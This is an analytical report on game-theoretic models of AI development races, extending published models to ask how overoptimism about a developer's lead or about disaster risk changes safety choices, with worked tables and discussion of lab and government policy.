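# AI Development Races When Developers Are Overoptimistic

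## What AI race models assume about beliefs

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to be the first to build very capable artificial intelligence. Safety work takes time and money, so the usual worry is that a developer afraid of losing its place will do less of it. Economists and AI safety researchers have studied this problem for more than a decade with mathematical models based on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They ask how cautious developers will be when each does what is best for itself.

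In nearly all of these models, a developer may not know how far ahead it is, but its guesses are right on average. People who start risky ventures are often too optimistic. *Mistaken self-perception and equilibrium* (Squintani, 2006) cites a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more and a third put it at 100%, although about three quarters of new businesses no longer exist after five years. An overoptimistic AI developer would systematically overrate its lead or its safety. It is not obvious in advance whether a race between such developers is more dangerous than a race between well-informed ones, because a developer that thinks it is far ahead may also think it has time to be careful.

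### Being unsure and being biased

Economists call the assumption of good judgement rational expectations. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' forecasts scatter around the prediction of the correct economic theory. Suppose a commuter's drive takes 30 minutes on average, but 20 on some mornings and 45 on others. If she allows 30 minutes, she will often be wrong, but nobody could tell her beforehand in which direction. She is uncertain but not biased, and heavier and more erratic traffic would only make her more uncertain. Her neighbour, who allows 20 minutes for the same drive every day, is biased and is late most of the time.

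Muth did not claim that forecasts are perfect, or that all firms make the same one. He also gave two reasons why mistakes might do little harm. Firms' errors tend to cancel out unless they are strongly correlated. And if the theory predicted prices much better than the firms did, an insider could make money by speculating or selling forecasts, which would close the gap. Both reasons fit a commodity market with many sellers better than they fit AI. A race with two or three leading developers has few errors to average, and the errors won't cancel if all the developers are too optimistic. It is also unclear who would profit from correcting a developer's private view of its own lead.

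A second assumption is that players have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received since. For example, two card players who each see only their own hand give different odds that the ace of spades is still in the deck, but they would agree if they showed each other their cards. The vast majority of economic work on people with different information assumes a common prior, implicitly or explicitly, as Morris observed in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). He asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but rarely accept that probabilities are too.

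The third ingredient is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In Britain, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right while everyone else keeps to the left. This also involves an unstated assumption about beliefs, because each driver has to be right about what the oncoming drivers will do.

The strictest version of rational expectations, a formula by the economist Thomas Sargent quoted in *Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026), assumes that the people in the model and the researcher who estimates it share one probability distribution, which is also the true one. This is a demanding assumption, yet rational expectations remain the default in most fields of economics, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of research on competing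 firms. The survey lists recent studies that dropped rational expectations and found substantial biases, for instance after the deregulation of American telecommunications and in the early years of fast food in Britain. Biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after changes of regulation, and frontier AI is a very new market.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

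A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only a tenth of the capability range. When μ is 0.5, abandoning every precaution could put the weakest team ahead of a careful leader.

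Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about who knows what. Teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, with each repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se. The cost is an added risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

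s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.6, each chooses about 0.83.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, the equilibrium is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. The denominator is easier to read as 1 + e(n − 1), that is, one plus the enmity towards each rival. Safety now rises with capability. A weak team seldom wins, so extra risk spoils few of its victories, while the same corner-cutting brings it comparatively many new ones. A strong team would be gambling with a success it already expects. For two teams with e = 0.6 the denominator is 1.6, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.5 and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.25.

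When all capabilities are public, what counts is the capability gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. The leader wins, and its safety is

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if the gap exceeds e. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is therefore 0.5 as well.

The leader chooses a safety of 0.5 because that is the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. To overtake, the runner-up must make up a gap of 0.3 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning at that level is worth about 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 (one minus the enmity) with probability 0.5, so its expected payoff is also 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.3 and standing by only 0.24, so the runner-up would overtake. The leader has no reason to go below 0.5, since that would only add risk to a race it is already winning.

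The three cases range from total ignorance of the teams' capabilities to full knowledge of them, and Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is the safest. No team is biased in any of the cases. Even a team that doesn't know its own capability knows the range it comes from, how many rivals it has, how much the teams dislike one another, and exactly how a given level of precaution affects the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that the information about capability could be made "uncertain and fuzzy", but that would make the teams less certain, not biased.

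### Later models, and what they leave out

Newer models are much richer and treat beliefs in much the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed of development at every moment while a safety threshold advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm has outrun the threshold. The firms know how the danger grows with the distance, and in the main version of the model each sees the other's capability. (In an extension, new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, and restraint becomes harder to sustain.)

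AI developers can race dangerously even without mistaken beliefs such as overoptimism. In the game that Tan (2025) analyses in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Rational players can then deploy even when the expected value, allowing for the risk, is negative. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the number of competitors passes a critical level, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. How much optimism adds to this recklessness, or whether it sometimes reduces it, remains an open question.

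The closest thing to an optimistic developer in this literature is a fictitious firm in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the paper's model, two firms push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good, and every step forward risks ending both firms' profits. The fictitious firm believes at every moment that its rival is about to stop, so it overestimates the profit from continuing and stops only when the risk outweighs even that inflated profit. *Racing to Ruin* proves that the two actual firms, which are rational rather than optimistic and see each other's moves at once, never go further than the fictitious firm would. This is because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too.

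No published model of an AI race seems to treat systematic optimism as a trait of the developers, though economists have modeled overconfident people in other settings, including teams, bargaining and contests with uncertain winners. The three safety formulas above come from published work, but the calculations below of how they change when a developer overrates its lead or underrates the danger are derived in this report. The reliability of those calculations depends on the algebra and on the simple model behind the formulas.

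### Overrating the lead and underrating the danger

A developer in the Armstrong model can be overoptimistic about its lead, about safety, or about both. Lead optimism means overrating its position relative to its rivals by some amount b. If the true gap is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the leader believes it is 0.4 ahead, and a runner-up with the same bias believes it is only 0.2 behind. If b is 0.4, both believe they are in front. Safety optimism means believing that the chance of disaster is k times its true value, with k below 1. If k is 0.4 and the true risk is 0.5, the developer believes the risk is 0.2.

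In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) draw a related distinction between three kinds of overconfidence that psychology researchers had often treated as one. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated herself. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has placed herself too high. The third kind is too much certainty, whatever the answer. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers to questions such as the length of the Nile, the true value lies inside the range less than half the time. Safety optimism is overestimation, and lead optimism is placing oneself too high. Excess certainty is different from both, because a developer can be far too sure of a pessimistic estimate.

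An organisation that overrates its safety cannot be assumed to overrate its lead as well. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance but rank themselves below others, while on easy tasks the pattern reverses. In one experiment they cite, participants put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average. Moore and Healy explain that people know little about how they themselves did and even less about how others did, so both estimates are biased towards what they expected beforehand, the estimate for others more so. A student who expected a score of 5 but got 2 might guess 3 for herself and 4 for everybody else.

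If making advanced AI safe is a hard task, this evidence points towards safety optimism and, if anything, away from lead optimism. But it's weak evidence about laboratories. Unlike the quiz-takers, laboratories chose their speciality, raised billions of dollars on the strength of it and have spent years watching their competitors' products.

In Moore and Healy's account, people can overestimate their scores without reasoning badly, because a quiz may be harder than they had reason to expect. Over many quizzes, some hard and some easy, these errors would cancel out, which is all that rational expectations require. But the race to build advanced AI may happen only once. If it ends badly, it could be very hard to tell whether the developers were biased or merely faced a harder problem than the evidence suggested.

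Al-Najjar and Uhlig go further and defend some beliefs that look like overconfidence. In their main example, two firms are about to enter a market. Past data show that one firm in such a pair is strong, with perhaps an 80% chance of low costs, and the other is weak, with a 20% chance. Both firms accept this, but each believes it is the strong one. They can't both be right, but the data record outcomes without firms' names, so they can never show which firm is wrong. Al-Najjar and Uhlig conclude that no outside observer can claim to know better than the firms. Their defense applies only where competitors differ a good deal, because a firm can't reasonably believe it is special if all firms perform alike.

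This is a good description of how lead optimism could coexist with accurate knowledge of an industry, but it fits AI imperfectly. The firms in the example have learned from a long record of similar cases in a stable environment, and no such record exists for races to advanced AI. AI developers also release products under their own names, which gives them some evidence about who is strong that the anonymous records in the example don't provide. And an observer who doesn't know which laboratory leads still knows that two laboratories can't both be ahead of each other.

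### What an optimist thinks its rivals believe

Squintani points out that an overconfident player can't know that it is overconfident, or it would revise its opinion of itself. Its rivals, however, may know. A modeler who gives a player a mistaken belief therefore has to decide what each player thinks the others believe, and there are two standard choices.

Under the first, the players agree to disagree. Each knows the other's belief, thinks it mistaken and keeps its own, like two football supporters who have each bet on their own side. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities (a common prior) cannot hold different opinions on a question once those opinions are common knowledge (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997, *Agreeing to Disagree*). Common knowledge means that everyone knows the opinions, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Each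 person would treat the other's differing opinion as evidence and adjust their own. So the modeller has to let the players start from different probabilities.

Researchers dispute whether rational players can have different starting beliefs. Hanson (2006) argues that people who agree enough about where their starting beliefs came from must have the same ones. On this view, an AI developer that attributes its rival's confidence to the self-selection of ambitious founders needs some reason to think its own confidence has a better source. Another common objection is that a theory with different starting beliefs can explain any behaviour, though *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* aims to show that definite results hold without a common prior.

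The second choice is to make the players unaware that they disagree, so that each assumes the other shares its view. *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2025) connects the two choices with a number γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 each player knows the other's view, and at γ = 1 each assumes the other shares its own. In between, each player knows that they disagree but underestimates by how much. For example, if a leader believes it is 0.5 ahead and the runner-up believes the gap is 0.1, then at γ = 0.5 the leader thinks the runner-up believes the gap is 0.3.

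How a developer prepares in a race depends on what it thinks its rivals believe. A leader that knows the runner-up thinks the gap is small has to guard against an attempt to overtake, even if it considers such an attempt foolish. If the leader instead assumes that the runner-up shares its optimistic view that the gap is large, it will be surprised by an attempt if the runner-up makes one.

Squintani gives an example in which an overconfident player can't make sense of how others respond to her. A founder presents a very bold business plan, hoping to prove her skill to an investor, who knows that founders are often deluded and turns her down. She can learn to expect the refusal but can't explain it, because she doesn't see that she might be deluded. Squintani proves that an equilibrium always exists if players only have to predict each other's behaviour correctly, and that its outcomes are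 the same as those of a game in which the players agree to disagree. If they must also understand the behaviour, the founder's game has no equilibrium. The problem disappears if she is one of many anonymous founders, because she can then believe that the investor is responding to the others, who really are deluded. A race between a few well-known laboratories looks more like the case of the single founder.

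Some conclusions hold whether or not people recognise each other's bias. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011) studied teams of two in which one or both members overrate themselves, and found that an overconfident member can end up better off than the members of a fully rational team under either assumption. But an overconfident member always did better when unaware that their colleague might be biased too.

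## When a developer overestimates its lead

A developer that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Leaders in the Armstrong model behave this way, and people seem to as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half steps, at a higher risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe moves, while those who fell behind still had reason to make them. These players were reacting to their real positions, but a developer that only believes it is ahead should also take more precautions than a well-informed one. Those precautions slow it down, and its rival may judge the gap differently.

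### The race in two moves

Armstrong and colleagues don't specify who moves first in a race where all capabilities are public. The effect of a mistaken belief is easiest to follow if the leader moves first by setting its safety level s. The runner-up, or laggard, sees this and either concedes or cuts its own safety enough to overtake.

Overtaking means going just below s − Δ, which is also what winning is then worth to the laggard. Conceding is worth s(1 − e), so it pays when

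s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or more simply es ≤ Δ.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, which gives the published formula s = Δ/e.

Here each developer acts on its own estimate of the gap. A leader that overrates its position by b chooses a safety level of (Δ + b)/e. A laggard with the same bias thinks it is only Δ − b behind, so when it tries to overtake, it cuts safety by b too little. The table shows the results when the true gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.6 and b is 0.06. Only the first row comes from the published model, and the others extend it.

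| Who overrates its position | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | (concedes) | Leader | 50% |
| Only the leader | 0.6 | 0.3 | Laggard | 70% |
| Only the laggard; the leader doesn't know | 0.5 | 0.26 | Leader | 50% |
| Both, and neither knows | 0.6 | 0.36 | Leader | 40% |
| Only the laggard; the leader knows | 1 | 0.76 | Leader | 0% |

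In the second row, the leader believes the gap is 0.36 and chooses a safety level of 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. The laggard knows the gap is smaller, and it gains more by overtaking with a safety level just under 0.3 than by conceding. The leader's extra caution loses it the race and raises the risk from 50% to 70%.

In the third row the leader chooses 0.5 and the laggard, which thinks it is only 0.24 behind, expects a cut to 0.26 to be enough. It needed to go below 0.2. The leader wins as it would have done anyway, and the risk doesn't change. (A failed attempt to overtake does no harm in this model, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.)

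When both developers are optimistic, the leader is again too careful for its real lead, but the laggard fails to take advantage because it cuts safety only to 0.36, when it needed to go below 0.3. The leader wins with safety at 0.6, and the race is safer than one between well-informed developers.

The leader in the last row estimates the gap correctly and knows that the laggard has misjudged it. The leader can predict that any attempt to overtake it will fall 0.06 short, however careful it is. So it takes every precaution and still wins.

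### How fragile the good results are

In the last three rows, the laggard cuts exactly as much as it thinks necessary. It might instead cut slightly more than 0.06 further, to make sure it wins. If both developers are optimistic, it then goes just below 0.3 and wins, and the risk is 70% instead of 40%. Against the leader that takes every precaution, it wins at just under 0.7, so the risk is 30% instead of zero.

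In the third row, the same extra cut would let the laggard win at just under 0.2, with a risk of 80%. But winning at that level is worth slightly less to the laggard than conceding, so it would make the cut only if it had already decided to overtake and added the margin afterwards.

Suppose the laggard's best guess of the gap is still 0.24, but it knows the true gap could equally well be anything within a distance w of that. It then has to choose its margin carefully, because a deeper cut in safety makes it more likely to win but makes winning worth less. When both developers are optimistic, the best compromise never takes the laggard's safety below 0.32, whatever the value of w, so it still loses. Against a leader at full safety, the laggard has more to gain from winning, and with w = 0.1 it cuts its safety to 0.66 and wins. The 40% result is therefore more robust than the zero, and a leader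 would be taking a big risk if it relied on its rival's overconfidence.

These sudden reversals all happen because the slightest advantage guarantees a win in the Armstrong model. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call this assumption extreme. Their model includes luck, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. They find that less decisive races are usually less dangerous. With luck included, an error of 0.06 would shift the odds slightly instead of changing the winner outright.

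Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. This matters for the fourth row, where the laggard has cut its safety to 0.36 without gaining anything. If the winner's safety has a weight of three quarters and the loser's a quarter, everybody's choices stay the same, and a laggard that concedes takes full precautions, the risk is 37.5% with correct beliefs and 46% when both developers are optimistic. Shared optimism therefore no longer reduces the risk unless the winner's weight is above about 87%.

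Emery and colleagues touch on mistaken beliefs but do not model them. They mention that a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and raise the risk. This happens in the two-move race, where a leader that is 0.3 ahead but thinks it is only 0.24 ahead chooses a safety of 0.4, wins, and leaves a risk of 60%. They also mention research on countries that are too optimistic about winning a war, but place their own work in a separate line of research, on uncertainty about rivals' capabilities.

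### Small errors and large ones

When only the leader is optimistic, the smallest errors create the most risk. Even a tiny error makes overtaking worthwhile for the laggard, which then wins with a safety level of just over 0.2 and a risk of nearly 80%. As the leader's error grows, the leader becomes more careful, so the laggard doesn't have to cut safety as far to overtake it. The risk falls to 70% at b = 0.06, back to 50% at b = 0.18 and 40% at b = 0.24. Beyond b = eΔ, the race is safer than it would have been with correct beliefs.

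Overestimating its lead leaves the leader worse off. At b = 0.24 the laggard wins with a safety of 0.6, which is worth 0.24 to the leader, less than half of the 0.5 it would have had with correct beliefs. The leader could protect itself by planning for a smaller lead than it believes it has. But if its estimate is right, this caution has a downside, because planning for a lead of 0.24 when the true lead is 0.3 gives the same 60% risk as the pessimist's case.

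If a shared error is larger than the gap between the developers, both believe they are ahead. They could then be the safest pair in this model or nearly the most dangerous, depending on whether they can see each other's choices. If b = 0.4, the real leader thinks it is 0.7 ahead and takes every precaution, while the real laggard thinks it is 0.1 ahead. A laggard that sees the leader's choice thinks it can win without cutting safety, so both are fully careful and the risk is zero. If neither can see the other's choice and each acts as a leader would, the laggard protects its supposed lead by choosing a safety level of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. That cut is more than enough to beat a rival at full safety, and the risk is 83%.

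### When capabilities are secret

Optimism is less dangerous if each developer knows only its own capability. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety of x/2 under the published formula. The more capable of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 66.7%.

If both teams overrate their own capability by 0.1 and neither suspects that anyone is biased, each chooses a safety level of (x + 0.1)/2, where x is its true capability. The better team still wins, with 0.05 more safety than before, and the risk falls to 61.7%. The very best teams would believe they are above the top of the capability range and would be more careful still, which lowers the risk by about another half a percentage point. The benefit shrinks as the number of teams grows. With five teams at the same enmity,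 the same bias lowers the risk by 2 percentage points.

Unequal optimism favours the less optimistic team. If one team overrates its capability by 0.1 and the other is accurate, the optimistic team wins only when it is more capable by over 0.1, which happens 40.5% of the time. The risk is about 64.9%, still slightly below the risk with correct beliefs. When capabilities were public, optimism on one side raised the risk, because the laggard could see that the leader had been too careful and cut its own safety to exploit the mistake. Here capabilities are private, so the rival can't see the mistake or exploit it.

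### Spending the lead on safety

One plan for advanced AI depends on the size of the leader's lead. The leader races now, then slows down when the technology becomes dangerous and uses its lead to make the technology safe. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the United States and its allies should be able to "cash in" part of their lead over China, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He thinks a two-year lead would give them enough time, but that with only two months the United States would have no margin and would almost certainly race.

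Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow them by a few years and give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that with tighter controls, the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes the lead at the time as at least several months and calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports a list of proposals from the think tank IFP that also includes extending the American lead to gain time for managing the risks of automated AI research.

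Suppose a leader believes it is 12 months ahead but is really 3 months ahead, complete safety takes 12 months of work, and enmity is 0.6 as before. With correct beliefs, the leader would do 5 months of safety work. Its rival could release first only by doing less than 2 months, and would rather concede, so the risk is 58%. The optimistic leader instead starts the full 12 months of safety work. Its rival reaches the same capability 3 months after the leader, does just under 9 months of safety work and releases first, so the risk is 25%.

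So in the model, this enormous mistake seems to help everybody except the leader. But the result depends on the rival being careful too. If the rival does less than 5 months of safety work, the risk is higher than if the leader had judged its lead accurately, and if the rival does none, disaster is certain in this model. Supporters of the plan do not expect a careful rival. Aschenbrenner fears that China could win by being less cautious, and Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. If they are right, overestimating the lead is very dangerous.

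A leader that discovers its mistake in time can limit the damage. If it learns after 3 months that its rival has caught up, it can still release after 5 months, as it would have with correct beliefs. But the mistake may be hard to discover. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the algorithms or finished models of American laboratories. A laboratory that didn't know about the theft would still believe it had a lead after losing it.

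A developer can also easily overestimate its lead by measuring it against the wrong competitor. A twelve-month American lead over China is of little use to an American company with an American competitor close behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind the leading one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI's builders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Amodei's answer is that democracies would put their own companies under common rules. Without such rules, how long a company can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead over its nearest competitor in any country.

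Anthropic's policy includes a plan of this kind. The company used to promise to stop training its models at a certain level of capability unless it could be sure they would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

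A company that overestimates its lead would keep this promise for longer than the facts justify, while one that underestimates it would drop the promise too soon. Requiring clear evidence at the start is a sensible guard against optimism, but ending the delay depends only on what the company believes. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitment applies. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so a small lead doesn't rule out a delay.

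Critics object to the plan even when the lead is real. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports export controls but reads Amodei's essay as a commitment to racing, and thinks this adversarial framing is unlikely to end well (*On The Adolescence of Technology*). The rival may also treat a call for caution as another competitive tactic. Chinese experts cited in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) see the American debate about slowing down as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. A rival that takes this view has little reason to slow down while the leader uses up its lead.

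Supporters could reply that months are a poor measure of a lead, because by then AI systems will do most of the safety research and will do it fast. If they did four months of human work in one month, a three-month lead would allow for 12 months of human work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that automated safety research would help a lot, but points out that how much time the AI systems have would still matter. AI systems could also speed up the rival's work on capabilities, which would close the gap sooner.

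Overrating the lead may do the most harm earlier, when governments and companies choose between plans. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful" and would offer a deal only once the United States is clearly going to win. That order is defensible with a two-year lead, but a three-month lead doesn't leave time for a year of safety work unless the rival slows down too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen recommend an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A government that believes it has plenty of time may not see why it needs such a deal.

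In January, Amodei considered it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models and use the time they gain wisely. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another on a Saturday that month.

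## When developers underestimate the risk of disaster

Developers that underestimate the danger usually take less care than they otherwise would, whereas those that overestimate their lead sometimes take more. Even developers that try to act responsibly can underestimate the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that such developers are likely to disagree about what is safe. When they disagree, at least some of them are wrong, and those that are too optimistic see the least reason to wait.

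### How optimism reduces safety

Safety optimism is easiest to add to the version of the Armstrong model in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Each team believes that the risk of disaster is k(1 − s), when it is really 1 − s. It therefore values winning at 1 − k(1 − s) instead of s. If it is equally optimistic about its rivals' AI, each extra win brings a gain of e[1 − k(1 − s)]. The rest of the calculation is as before, except that cutting safety by ε now seems to add a risk of only kε. Gain and cost balance when

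e[1 − k(1 − s)]/μ = k/n,

which gives

s = 1 + μ/(en) − 1/k,

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. At k = 1 this is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues published. The rest is an extension of it.

Two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5 if they judge the risk correctly, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both believe the risk is 0.8 times its true value, they each choose 0.25 and the risk is 75%.

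The teams believe that this risk is 60% (0.8 times 75%), which is more than well-informed teams would accept, so optimism makes the race look more dangerous even to the optimists. At a safety level of 0.5, they think they have a 60% chance of success, so winning seems worth 0.6. They think they lose only 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 per unit of safety they cut. Each team therefore keeps cutting until winning seems worth no more than 0.4, which happens when the perceived risk reaches 60%. Both would rather be back at 0.5, but either team would do worse if it returned there alone.

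At k = 2/3, the teams abandon all precautions and disaster is certain, though each still thinks it has a one in three chance of success. Stronger optimism can't make the outcome any worse, but it lowers the teams' estimate of the risk, which falls to 40% at k = 0.4.

Optimism can also make an otherwise safe race dangerous. If μ is 2, so that skipping precautions gives a team less of an advantage, two well-informed teams with an enmity of 1 take every precaution. If the teams are overoptimistic, with k = 0.8, they choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 25%.

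A developer may also be optimistic only about its own AI. At an enmity of 1 this makes no difference, because a rival's success is then worth nothing. At an enmity of 0.6, again with μ = 1, the risk is 17% if both teams have correct beliefs, 42% if both are optimistic about everybody's AI, and 50% if each is optimistic only about its own. The risk is highest in the last case because a team that thinks its rival's AI is more dangerous than its own has an additional reason to win.

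### What exactly the developer gets wrong

These results depend on the kind of mistake developers make. Suppose two teams at a safety level of 0.5 put their chance of success at 60% when it is really 50%. They might believe that every risk is 0.8 times its true size, that every risk is 10 percentage points lower than it is, or that every chance of success is 1.2 times its true size. These beliefs give the same estimate at a safety level of 0.5 but different estimates at other levels, so they lead to different races.

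| Mistaken belief | Safety chosen | True risk | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Risk is 0.8 times its true size | 0.25 | 75% | 60% |
| Risk is 10 points lower | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| Success is 1.2 times as likely | 0.5 | 50% | 40% |

A team with the first of these mistaken beliefs underestimates what precautions achieve, so it gives them up for little in return. A team that underestimates every risk by 10 points is right about what each precaution achieves but values winning too highly. In the last row, the team overrates the value of winning and of its precautions by the same factor, so its choice doesn't change.

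Predicting how a developer will behave therefore requires knowing both how large it thinks the risk is and how much it thinks the risk would rise if it took fewer precautions. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that disagreement about what additional safety work achieves matters more than proportional disagreement about the size of the risk.

Some mistakes may not affect how developers behave. In Tan's game, players who underestimate the size of the shared catastrophe would act just like players who don't, because that size cancels out of their decision.

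There is also some evidence that people in a race pay little attention to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, some players faced a maximum setback risk of 60% and others 90%, yet both groups chose the unsafe move about equally often. If a real difference of 30 percentage points has so little effect, underestimating the risk by a similar amount might not have much effect either. But a setback in the experiment only cost players their own winnings from one game, so it is a poor model of a disaster that would hurt everybody.

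### When the laggard is the optimist

The laggard's beliefs about risk matter more than the leader's in the two-move race, where capabilities are public and the leader sets its safety level first. Suppose again that the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. A well-informed leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a well-informed laggard concedes.

If only the leader is optimistic (k = 0.8) and it knows that the laggard isn't, nothing changes. The leader still chooses a safety level of 0.5, the highest that will keep the laggard from overtaking.

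An optimistic laggard is more willing to try to overtake the leader. If the leader doesn't know about the optimism and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard overtakes with a level just under 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader does know, it has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, so that the laggard couldn't overtake even by taking no precautions. The risk is then 70%, and the leader only narrowly prefers this to letting the laggard win.

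A lagging developer's overconfidence can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on what it is overconfident about. A developer that overestimates how close it is to the leader may cut safety by too little to overtake, but one that underestimates the technology's risk will cut safety more readily.

### Safety improvements, real and imagined

People often respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, an effect economists call risk compensation. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Making a system safer can even lead to more accidents. *Notes on risk compensation* observes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

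In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the same thing can happen in a technology race. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. They gain knowledge at random, in steps. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state may benefit from waiting, because it can deploy without any risk once it reaches the top level of knowledge.

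In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. If the risk from using the most powerful version is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and, if the laggard catches up, deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, each state always deploys the most powerful version it has. A modest improvement in safety can therefore remove the states' reason for caution.

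Stafford and colleagues assume that the improvement is real, but their model can also be applied to an imagined one. Suppose the most powerful version carries a risk of 22%. With the other values from their example, the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster in the safest equilibrium, because the states hold back. If researchers reduce the risk to 16%, the states stop holding back and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. If both states wrongly believe that the risk has fallen to 16%, they act just as recklessly while the technology remains as dangerous as before, and the chance of disaster is about 24%.

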